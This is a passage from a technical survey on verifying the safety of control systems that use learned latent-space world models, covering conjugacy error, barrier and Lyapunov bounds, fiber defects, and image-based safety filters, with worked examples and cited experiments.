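Premise 4 then becomes R̄ ⊆ S_z. A latent state is excluded from S_z if even one physical state that encodes to it is unsafe. In the example, S_z is empty because every value of x₁ is compatible with x₂ > 0.5, so no proof based on this encoder can succeed.

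A user can also make the decoded set sound by enlarging it. For a true state x and a latent prediction z, the triangle inequality gives

‖x − d(z)‖ ≤ ‖x − d(E(x))‖ + ‖d(E(x)) − d(z)‖ ≤ r + L_d ‖E(x) − z‖

Here r is the largest reconstruction error, the distance between a physical state and its decoded encoding, and L_d is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. With r = 0.05 m, L_d = 3 m per latent unit and the latent errors from the formula above, the true state is within the following distance of the decoded prediction:

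| Time | Latent error | Physical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.034 | 0.153 m |
| 2 s | 0.128 | 0.433 m |
| 3 s | 0.382 | 1.195 m |
| 4 s | 1.072 | 3.266 m |

If the decoded prediction passes 0.4 m from an obstacle after two seconds, the machine appears safe based on the unenlarged set, but it could be touching the obstacle.

The value of r has to hold at every state the machine reaches, but training normally gives only an average. In the two-variable example, the reconstruction error is |x₂|, so the quality of the bound depends on how well the user knows x₂, the variable that the encoder discards.

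### Lyapunov and barrier functions with slack

Instead of computing a reachable set, a user can look for a function that proves the latent model stays safe. A barrier function h is non-negative only at latent states in S_z, and under the latent model it satisfies

∇h(z) · G(z) ≥ −αh(z)

for some positive number α. As h approaches zero, it can fall only ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Lutkus and colleagues calculate how much of this guarantee survives on the real system. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the true motion is

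∇h · G(E(x)) + ∇h · [E′(x) f(x) − G(E(x))]

The first term is at least −αh(E(x)). In the second, the bracket has size at most γ, and the gradient of h has size at most its Lipschitz constant L. Together:

d/dt h(E(x)) ≥ −αh(E(x)) − Lγ

On the real system, h can therefore become negative, but if it starts at or above −Lγ/α, it never falls below that value. The machine is safe if every latent state with h ≥ −Lγ/α is in S_z. Rescaling the latent coordinates multiplies L and γ by reciprocal factors, so the margin Lγ/α does not change.

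The same calculation works for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and decays at a rate of at least ρ under the latent model. On the real system, V settles at or below Lγ/ρ but may not decay to zero. In discrete time, where the latent model multiplies V by at most ρ at each step, the bound is Lγ/(1 − ρ).

Lutkus and colleagues tested the barrier result on two simulated vehicles, one of which they controlled. The six state variables are the positions and headings of both vehicles. The hand-written encoder keeps the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance of size up to 1 acts on the controlled vehicle, so γ = 1. The function h is the distance between the vehicles minus 5, which gives L = 1. With α = 2, the margin Lγ/α is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a distance of at least 4.5, the required minimum. In the simulation,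 the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, and the controlled vehicle still reached its goal while keeping the required distance.

The two premises that are hardest to establish are easy to meet in this example. The conjugacy error was known in advance, and the encoder keeps the relative position, so it loses no information needed to determine safety.

In the second study, they learned everything from data. The system was a cart balancing a pole, and the encoder compressed its four state variables to two. They estimated L as 25.60, γ as 0.0183 and ρ as 0.85, which gives a limit on V of about 3.13. Measuring the effect of the conjugacy error on V directly, without multiplying two worst cases, gave 1.93. The largest level of V that stayed inside the region they had examined was 6.71. For any level between 3.13 and 6.71, the theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the set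 where V is below that level. This leaves little room for error, because a conjugacy error of 0.04 would raise the lower limit to 6.8 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Even a V of exactly zero would not prove that the pole is upright and the cart at rest, because a smooth map from four variables to two gives many physical states, not only the target, the same encoding. In the simulations, the system converged to the target from a larger set of starting states than the theorem covers, but the theory does not explain why. Lutkus and colleagues note that they did not rigorously verify the cart-pole system, because they checked the conditions on a grid of points and estimated the regions from simulated trajectories.

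### Starting from a set of possible states

The theorems of Lutkus and colleagues assume that the encoder receives the exact physical state. With noisy sensors, evaluating h at the encoding of a single estimate says nothing about the other states that the machine could be in. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, therefore encode the whole set of possible states:

1. Put a box around the estimated state, with a half-width for each variable that covers its estimation error.
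2. Pass the box through the encoder layer by layer as a zonotope. Linear layers map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For each curved activation function, the method substitutes a straight line and adds an interval that covers the difference.
3. Compute the lowest value of h on the resulting latent set. For a linear function h(z) = w·z + b and a zonotope with centre c and directions g₁, g₂, …, this is w·c + b − Σ|w·gⱼ|.
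4. Choose the control input closest to the intended one that still satisfies the barrier condition at the worst point of the set.

The result of step 2 contains the encoding of every state in the box, as premise 1 requires.

They tested this on a simulated drone that carries a load on a rigid rod through a 1.2 m by 1.2 m gate. The encoder compresses the system's 16 state variables to eight. Three linear barrier functions cover the vertical clearance, the sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. The assumed estimation errors were 0.05 for positions and velocities and 0.02 for angles and their rates. In five scenarios of increasing difficulty, the controller that used sets passed through the gate in all five. A controller that used only the point estimate succeeded once, and one that subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 from h succeeded twice. Of 3324 evaluations of the barrier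 functions, 135 (4.1%) were positive at the point estimate but negative somewhere in the set.

The comparison with a fixed margin is rather weak. The average gap between the point value and the lowest value was 0.070 for vertical clearance, 0.017 for sideways clearance and 0.006 for swing energy, so a single margin of 0.031 was bound to be too small for vertical clearance. A separate fixed margin for each function, equal to its largest observed gap, would have been at least as cautious as the set at every step of these runs. Wu and colleagues argue that such margins would be unnecessarily large most of the time, but they do not report testing them.

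Premise 2 is a bigger problem. In 547 validation steps near the gate, the largest conjugacy error was 2.46. For the vertical clearance, the controller reserved 0.36 for errors in the latent dynamics, enough to cover 99.5% of the observed errors in that direction. Covering the worst conjugacy error would have required a reserve of about 2.69. The margins for all three functions were negative (−2.33, −1.48 and −0.67), and Wu and colleagues state that their model does not yet achieve a formally certified transfer. The five successful passages are therefore experimental evidence that the theorem does not guarantee. The controller also used the true equations to calculate the effect of each control input.

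Noise still matters after the start if the controller acts on encoded readings. The definition of conjugacy error uses the closed-loop motion f(x), in which the controller receives E(x). If the controller instead receives the encoding of a noisy reading, the machine gets a slightly different input, and γ has to cover every input that the allowed noise could cause.

### Estimating the conjugacy error

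The largest error in a few hundred samples is only a lower limit on γ. With noisy sensors, it may not even be that, because users have to compute it from readings. In discrete time, they can calculate the latent residual

rₖ = E(yₖ₊₁) − G(E(yₖ))

where E(yₖ) is now the encoding of the actual reading and G predicts the next latent state. If each reading is within ε of its noise-free value and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L_E, each encoding is off by at most L_E ε. The argument that bounded the model error for measured states then gives

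conjugacy error at step k ≤ ‖rₖ‖ + (1 + L_G) L_E ε

With ε = 0.001, L_G = 1 and an encoder that stretches distances by up to a factor of 20, the noise term is 0.04, which alone would make the theorem useless in the cart-pole study.

This inequality covers only the states in the recording, while γ has to hold on a whole region of physical states, including their unmeasured coordinates. In the two-variable system with a sensor for x₁ only, if x₂ were close to zero in every recording, the residuals would be close to zero too, and a user might conclude that the latent model is nearly perfect. But when x₂ reaches 1, the conjugacy error is 0.1. A Lipschitz constant can extend the bound to unrecorded states only if the user knows how far they are from the recorded ones, and readings of x₁ alone do not give the distance in x₂.

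In the theorems of Lutkus and colleagues, the physical region contains every state whose encoding lies in a chosen latent region. If the encoder discards a coordinate, the latent region puts no limit on that coordinate, so the physical region can be infinitely large. For the cart and pole, they used a bounded part of the physical region, which they estimated from simulated trajectories. On a real machine, a discarded coordinate could drift out of the tested region while the latent state stayed well inside the latent region. Lutkus and colleagues leave partial observability, including control from camera images, to future work.

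### Sound abstractions with set-valued latent dynamics

When an encoder merges states that move differently, a latent model with a single prediction must have a conjugacy error. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, illustrates this with a system whose next state is

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.1x₁ − x₂

and an encoder that keeps only the sum, z = x₁ + x₂. The next latent state is 1.1x₁, which z does not determine. For example, the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have z = 0, but their next latent states are 1.1 and −1.1. Any single prediction is wrong by at least 1.1 for one of them.

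Reed and colleagues therefore let the latent model predict a set. For each z, this set should contain the next latent state of every physical state that the encoder maps to z. Their method has four main parts:

1. **A restricted encoder.** Each output of the encoder is a convex function of the physical state. The weight matrices have full rank, and the activation functions are strictly increasing. According to their analysis, the physical states with a given encoding then form one connected set, as do the possible next latent states. An ordinary network can fold the space and give two distant regions the same encoding.
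2. **A regression with an extra input.** A Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a prediction and a standard deviation σ, learns the next latent state as a function of z and an additional variable c. This variable stands for whatever the encoder discarded. Running through all values of c produces the predicted set, and the method then enlarges the set by up to Bσ in each coordinate. B is an assumed limit on how irregular the true function can be.
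3. **Regions of the latent space.** The method encodes many sample points from each unsafe region, takes their convex hull and enlarges it so that, with high confidence, it contains the encoding of the whole region. For the goal, it keeps only latent states that no state outside the goal can have.
4. **A finite graph.** The method divides the latent space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the enlarged prediction from the first touches the second. Standard software then finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe cells.

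If a cell passes, every physical state in its preimage satisfies the requirement, with a confidence of at least 99.99% in the experiments. This confidence covers the sampling in the third part but not the assumed value of B. Reed and colleagues use their learned decoder for training and to start the search for the physical states that belong to a cell. They give no guarantee for the decoder, and the proof does not depend on it.

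They compressed systems with 3, 6 and 26 variables to two latent coordinates. The table shows averages over five trials:

| System | Share of the latent domain verified | Time to build the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 99.999% | 495 s |
| 6 variables, no obstacle | 100% | 1817 s |
| 6 variables, one obstacle | 47% | 4227 s |
| 26 variables, robot with range sensors | 48% | 6239 s |

For comparison, a similar method applied directly to the six variables, in the version without an obstacle, ran for 3064 seconds and proved only that states already in the goal reach it. Working in latent space is faster but loses precision. In the version with an obstacle, the researchers simulated trajectories from cells that the method had marked as certain to fail, and about 60% of the trajectories reached the goal safely. In the 26-variable system, a robot steers through a room using 24 range readings.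 One latent region near an obstacle contained the starting points of both a safe and an unsafe trajectory, so no sound method could have certified that region as safe.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the recorded states are complete and free of noise. The user also needs a value for B, which can come from a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and a set known to contain every state the system can reach in one step. The 26-variable system fits the smoothness assumption poorly, because a range reading jumps when the edge of an obstacle comes into view. Reed and colleagues argue that the extra variable c makes the learned function continuous again but enlarges the predicted sets. They list the treatment of noise in the latent space as an open question.

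### Learned safety filters

Many robots work from camera images, without a complete state or a simple description of what counts as unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for this case. It monitors a robot's intended actions and takes over when a failure would otherwise become unavoidable.

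The filter is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates whether a system can still avoid failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is negative exactly at the failure states, and f(x, u) the next state. The value function V satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

If V(x) is negative, the system will fail whatever it does. Nakamura and colleagues replace x with the latent state of a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions from images. They replace ℓ with a classifier trained on images labeled safe or unsafe, and use reinforcement learning to approximate V.

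This procedure does not provably satisfy any of the four premises. The filter encodes one observation, not every state that could have produced it, and nobody has bounded the world model's error. If the world model is stochastic, the equation averages V over the predicted next states, so a rare failure can have little effect on the result. The classifier can also label an unsafe latent state as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

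The experiments do show that such filters can prevent many failures. One experiment used a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle, where the truly safe and unsafe states could be computed for comparison. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a filter that learned from the true state. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 cases, compared with 246 for the true-state filter.

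In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real arm that picked up an open bag of sweets, the filter reduced the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, and three of the four spills with the filter involved a single sweet. Each controller had only 15 runs, so the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be between about 8% and 55%.

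The filter still worked for bags of the same brand in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two stiffer types of bag from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the world model could not predict how they would move. If this is right, the conjugacy error was large although the encoding looked normal, and a monitor that checks only whether latent states look familiar would have missed the problem.

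A learned value function may not be a barrier function to which the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues applies. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that existing training methods produce value functions that are incompatible with barrier-based filtering. One reason is that these methods train only on data from the safety controller, so the values are inaccurate for the actions of the robot's normal controller, where the filter needs them. Calibrating the filter's threshold does not prove that the theorem applies either. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses held-out data to choose the threshold for its baseline Hamilton–Jacobi filter, but the filter's value function is still a learned estimate.

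Latent filters also assume that the latent state contains the variables that determine safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), controllers behaved unsafely in experiments that violated this assumption.

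## Safety information that the encoder discards

If safety depends on a variable that the encoder discards and that does not affect the latent state, a latent model can predict the encoded motion perfectly while the machine becomes unsafe. The conjugacy error and the barrier slack from the previous section are then both zero.

### An exact model of an unsafe system

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give an example with two state variables:

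dx₁/dt = u,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − a x₂

One can think of x₁ as the speed of a motor and x₂ as the temperature of its windings, in suitable units. Running the motor heats the windings, which cool at rate a. The encoder keeps only the speed, so z = x₁, and the latent model dz/dt = u is exact. From here on, h(x) is the true safety of the physical state and φ(z) is the latent barrier function:

h(x) = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂,  φ(z) = 1 − z

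The motor is safe as long as h(x) is not negative. Suppose it runs at a constant speed of 0.5 with u = 0, and x₂ starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier function then equals 0.5 at all times. The temperature tends to 0.5/a, so its upper limit is 0.8 or 0.5/a, whichever is larger:

| Cooling rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier φ | Lower limit of true safety h |
|---|---|---|---|
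| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or negative | none | 0.5 | none |

With good cooling, true safety never falls below 0.1. At a = 0.5 the margin shrinks to zero, and with poorer cooling the motor becomes unsafe. When a is negative, hot windings generate more heat than they lose, so the temperature grows exponentially. The latent state is 0.5 in every row.

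### The fiber defect

A fiber is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to one latent state. In the example, each fiber consists of one speed combined with every temperature. To measure how much safety can vary along a fiber, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state x_z on each one and define the fiber defect:

D(z) = sup { h(x_z) − h(x) : x is reachable and E(x) = z }

The defect is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at the reference state. For a reference temperature of zero, h(x_z) is 0.5. At a = 0.8, the lowest reachable value of h is 0.1, so the defect is 0.4. Invertible changes of latent coordinates do not change the fibers, so they do not affect the defect.

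The definition counts only reachable states. The induced latent safe set of Lutkus and colleagues counts all states, so in the example it is empty for every cooling rate, because a high enough temperature is dangerous at any speed. With a = 0.8, however, the motor never gets that hot.

The transfer theorem of Mootz and colleagues has three conditions:

1. The barrier function satisfies its inequality at rate α on the latent model, the conjugacy error is at most γ, and the gradient of φ has size at most L.
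2. The fiber defect is at most some finite number D̄ on every reachable fiber.
3. The barrier function does not overstate safety at the reference states: φ(z) ≤ h(x_z).

If φ starts at or above −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The result of Lutkus and colleagues implies that φ never falls below −Lγ/α. The true state is on the fiber over z, so its safety is at least h(x_z) − D(z), and h(x_z) is at least φ(z) by the third condition.

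The guaranteed value is negative, so the user has to build both margins into the filter. For example, if Lγ/α is 0.1 and D̄ is 0.4, the filter should enforce φ ≥ 0.5 on the latent model. Conjugacy error can then reduce φ to as low as 0.4 on the real system, and the fiber defect can make h up to 0.4 lower than φ, so h stays at or above zero. The user also has to check that the barrier inequality still holds for this stricter limit.

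Computing the defect exactly requires the reachable set of the physical system, which the latent model was supposed to make unnecessary. Mootz and colleagues therefore derive a cruder bound. Suppose the discarded variables start within V₀ of zero, any two of their values converge at a rate of at least a, and the rest of the system drives them by at most κ. They then stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states on one fiber differ by at most 2(V₀ + κ/a). Multiplying this difference by the steepest slope of h along the fiber gives a bound on the defect. For the motor at a = 0.8, the bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, which is more than three times the true defect of 0.4 and too large to prove safety. The bound also requires a guaranteed cooling rate, which has to come from physics or a separate measurement because the latent state contains no information about cooling.

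A better sensor does not reduce the fiber defect, because an encoder that discards the temperature would discard even an exact reading of it. The sets that Wu and colleagues pass through the encoder cover a different error, the error in the estimated state, which shrinks as the sensors improve.

### When no certificate is possible

Mootz and colleagues call φ a certificate if φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) at every reachable state, so that a non-negative φ always means that the machine is safe. They prove that no certificate may exist if the discarded variable has three properties together:

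- it never affects the latent state,
- it is unstable,
- true safety has no lower limit along the reachable part of the fiber.

The proof compares two runs of the motor at a = −0.1, both with x₁ = 0. In the first, x₂ stays at zero and h stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows. The motor becomes unsafe after about 30 seconds, and after a minute h is about −19. The latent state is zero throughout both runs, so φ has the same value in both. A certificate would need this value to be below every value of h in the second run, which is impossible because h has no lower bound there.

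Without the third property, a certificate can exist even though the variable is hidden and unstable. For example, if the temperature term were 0.5 tanh(x₂), it could never exceed 0.5, and φ(z) = 0.5 − z would be a valid certificate. The result also applies only to guarantees without a time limit. If the user knows that x₂ starts no higher than 0.1, h is at least 0.63 after 20 seconds, so a reachability proof for that period can succeed.

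Monitoring the latent state while the machine runs does not help either. The two runs produce the same latent states and inputs at every instant, so any alarm computed from them must go off in both runs or in neither. This includes alarms that compare the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the current observation. For example, *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a filter that becomes more cautious when the two differ. This is sensible when the model is inaccurate, but in the motor example the difference is always zero.

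### Safety-detectability

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues almost completely determine which discarded variables matter. Let dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with latent state z = Cx and a controller that uses only z. If two states produce the same latent history, they also receive the same inputs, so their difference d obeys dd/dt = Ad whatever the controller does. This difference consists of hidden modes, some of which decay while others grow. An affine safety function is safety-detectable if it does not depend on any hidden mode that grows.

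This is a weaker requirement than detectability, which forbids growing hidden modes altogether. For the motor:

| Hidden temperature | Safety depends on it | Detectable | Safety-detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decays (a > 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Grows (a < 0) | no | no | yes |
| Grows (a < 0) | yes | no | no |

If the initial set and the observable part of the state are bounded, safety-detectability guarantees a finite fiber defect. If the system is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists, provided the initial set contains a small ball around some state from which the system does not become safer without limit. The result excludes hidden modes that neither grow nor decay exponentially. For example, when a = 0, the temperature would stay constant on its own, but a steadily running motor raises it forever.

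A user can run this test before training a controller or barrier function, but the test requires the matrices of the physical system, including the hidden part. A finite defect may also be too large to be useful. For example, at a = 0.25 the motor passes the test, but its defect is 1.0 and it becomes unsafe.

Standard training does not prevent an encoder from discarding a growing mode. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study models that learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. A second training term keeps the latent states spread out in a normal distribution, so that the encoder cannot map everything to one point. If the unstable variables do not affect the stable ones, an encoder that keeps only the stable variables, suitably rescaled, predicts perfectly, and its output can have exactly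 the required distribution. This encoder minimises both training terms, but no controller that uses only its output can stabilise the system.

As a remedy, they train another network to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, they prove that exact reconstruction prevents the encoder from discarding any direction that the actions can reach within the sequence. In the motor example, the input changes the speed and the speed changes the temperature, so an encoder that kept only the speed would not allow exact reconstruction. But the encoder can still discard a variable that the actions cannot influence, such as the position of a fixed obstacle.

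### Two kinds of encoder for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to each side. True safety is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. Their first encoder kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In one run the cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and in another it started at 1.5 m, moving at 0.5 m/s. The two latent histories were identical, but the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

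The researchers then trained small neural networks to encode the four state variables as two latent coordinates. Training rewarded a good latent model and good imitation of an expert controller. Half of the encoders also had a safety readout, an extra training term that rewards the encoder if a linear function of z recovers the cart's position. The researchers trained 30 encoders of each type from different random seeds, but excluded one encoder without the readout because its controller drove the cart off the track.

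| | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Mean estimated conjugacy error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable if the largest value of the barrier function exceeds the sum of the two estimated margins, because the theorem could then guarantee safety for at least some latent states. The conjugacy error would not have helped to choose between the two types of encoder, because its ranges overlap and its average is higher for the better type, the encoders with the readout. Even the margin Lγ/α, which rescaling does not change, was higher with the readout, averaging 0.345 against 0.195. The ranges of the estimated defect did not overlap between the two types. Since h falls by 0.5 per metre, a defect of 0.803 corresponds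 to a difference of about 1.6 m in the cart's position. Some plain encoders mapped a cart near the centre and one 1.5 m away to almost the same latent state.

The exact number of encoders with a usable bound depends on the rate α, which is 4 in the table. At α = 1, the margin for conjugacy error is four times as large, and only 3 of the 30 readout encoders had a usable bound. No plain encoder had one at any of the four rates tested.

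The researchers estimated both margins from samples, so a usable bound does not prove safety. They looked for large drops in h between visited states with nearly equal encodings, and also searched along the fibers, but either method can give too high or too low a value. The bound also did not predict which controllers would fail in these tests, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. But in one run with the excluded plain encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier function was still 0.26. The experiment also required the true states, their rates of change and an expert that used them, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

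### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy show similar failures on a real robot arm and distinguish two causes. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure only after it has happened.

To study the first, they had the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax reached 72 °C. A filter trained with colour and infrared images did so in all 20 trials, while one trained with colour images alone failed in 17 of 20.

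A simulated vehicle on a hot surface shows how this can happen. Overheating became visible in the colour images only after the vehicle left the surface. The filter had been trained to avoid images of failure, and keeping the vehicle on the surface was the surest way to avoid them. The filter therefore learned to stop the vehicle there, and the vehicle overheated without any visible sign.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show rice on the plate but not rice inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so once.

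To detect estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and I(Y; X) is the amount by which the observation reduces it. The ratio I(Y; X)/H(Y) is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it determines the label. For the wax, the ratio was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with infrared images. The corresponding classification accuracies were 87% and 97%. Accuracy makes the colour camera look much better than it is because most of the wax images are safe, so a classifier can score well while rarely predicting danger.

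The estimate comes from a linear classifier applied to the encoder's output, and it is a lower bound on the true value. A low score could therefore also mean that the classifier missed information the output contains. A high score does not rule out a prediction gap. For the rice, for example, colour images scored 0.962 because they clearly show spills that have already happened.

Prediction gaps require a different test, in which Kim and colleagues run the model 16 steps ahead and compare its predicted safety labels with the real ones. Averaged over all the rice data, the models with and without touch predicted almost equally well. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

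### Mitigations and their cost in caution

To fix the problem with the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared images only in training. The encoder still received only colour images, but the model had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information did not improve, at 0.15, because the colour images contained no more information than before. Kim and colleagues cannot say exactly where the benefit came from, but the results suggest that the model learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. The filter still could not time the lift accurately. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it acted at 0.52 on average with a standard deviation of 0.21, while the filter with an infrared camera acted at 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

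For the rice, they kept the model and calibrated the filter's threshold by conformal prediction. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record 50 spills, and note the highest spill probability that the model predicted for the movement that caused each one.
2. Use the sixth-lowest of these 50 values as the threshold.
3. Block any new movement whose predicted spill probability reaches the threshold.

If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that this probability falls below the threshold, so that the filter lets the spill through, is therefore at most 6/51, or just under 12%.

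A poor model gets a very low threshold. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of 50 trials and the colour-only filter in 18%.

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because a certificate must hold at every reachable state, while conformal calibration only limits the average rate of accepted failures. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter must accept both or block both, so calibration can reduce those failures only by also blocking safe actions.

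A threshold can also guard against unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack, this reduced failures from 30% with an ordinary latent filter to 20%, but unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. Their conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, not missed failures. The networks could all agree because they predict the motor's latent state correctly, even while its windings overheat.

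### Overlap

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how conservative a safety filter must be because of its encoder. The fiber defect is unsuitable for this because it requires true states and a numerical safety function, and users often have only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. Two recorded images also almost never have exactly the same encoding, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

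For example, suppose 100 safe and 21 unsafe transitions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

The overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe transition must block B and C, which also blocks 40 safe transitions. It doesn't need to block any other cell. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can block.

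Overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% if one cell holds everything and zero if each cell holds a single transition. More data can also raise it, because one new unsafe transition can make a whole cell count toward the overlap. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but has little meaning by itself.

The researchers compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball around a block that is visible only in the camera image. The first encoder belongs to the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same kind of world model, but trained with safety labels. The third is a separate network trained only to predict safety. For each encoder, they trained a classifier and set its threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

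| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7% when using the separate encoder.

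All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but the filter on the world model's encoder accepted 15% of the unsafe actions involving the block. Conformal calibration controls the average acceptance rate across all unsafe actions, so a filter can meet its target while regularly missing one kind of danger.

A better classifier could separate safe from unsafe actions within a cell, and the trained filters did block far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest. But no classifier can separate two situations with the same latent state and the same action. To test for this, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The world model's encodings of the two scenes were practically identical. Its filter blocked the push in both scenes of 484 pairs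 and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs.

The world model in this test already used the action-reconstruction training of Toso and colleagues, but its encoder still discarded the block's position, presumably because pushing the ball does not move the block. The separate encoder receives the same images, so it can recover what the first encoder discarded, but nothing that the images do not show.

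The number of blocked actions also depends on how well the classifier learns. The same small classifier blocked 26% of safe actions when it received the full physical state, more than it blocked with the separate encoder. The results come from one maze and one kind of world model. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit does not strictly apply to actions the planner chooses.

### What memory can recover

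Another objection is that a filter could infer the missing variable from the history of latent states. This works if the variable affects that history. Suppose the temperature slows or speeds up the motor slightly:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

Then x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c, so the rate of change of the latent state reveals the temperature. Any error in this rate is divided by c. If the filter compares two latent states 0.1 seconds apart, each accurate to 0.001, the error in the average temperature over that interval can be as large as 0.02/c:

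| Influence c | Error in x₂ | Error in h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

At c = 0.01 the estimate is useless, because the user already knew that x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. Comparing latent states one second apart reduces the error to 0.2, but the temperature may change during that second, so the user needs to know how it evolves. An observer can combine many readings in this way.

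A longer history does not remove the effect of a persistent model error. If the equation for dz/dt is wrong by up to 0.02, this can add as much as 2 to the error in x₂ when c = 0.01. Weak influence also makes a missing variable hard to notice, because a latent model that ignores the temperature has a conjugacy error of only c|x₂|. Omitting the variables that are hardest to recover therefore reduces the model's apparent accuracy the least. Mootz and colleagues leave open how the noise and the required length of history scale for learned encoders as this influence disappears.

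The robot experiments suggest that adding memory is often not enough. The colour-only filter for the wax had a recurrent latent state, which carries information forward from earlier images, and it still failed in 85% of trials. One can't work out the pan's temperature from its time on the hotplate without also knowing the starting temperature and the heating rate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that memory can also go out of date if the world changes and no new observation corrects it.

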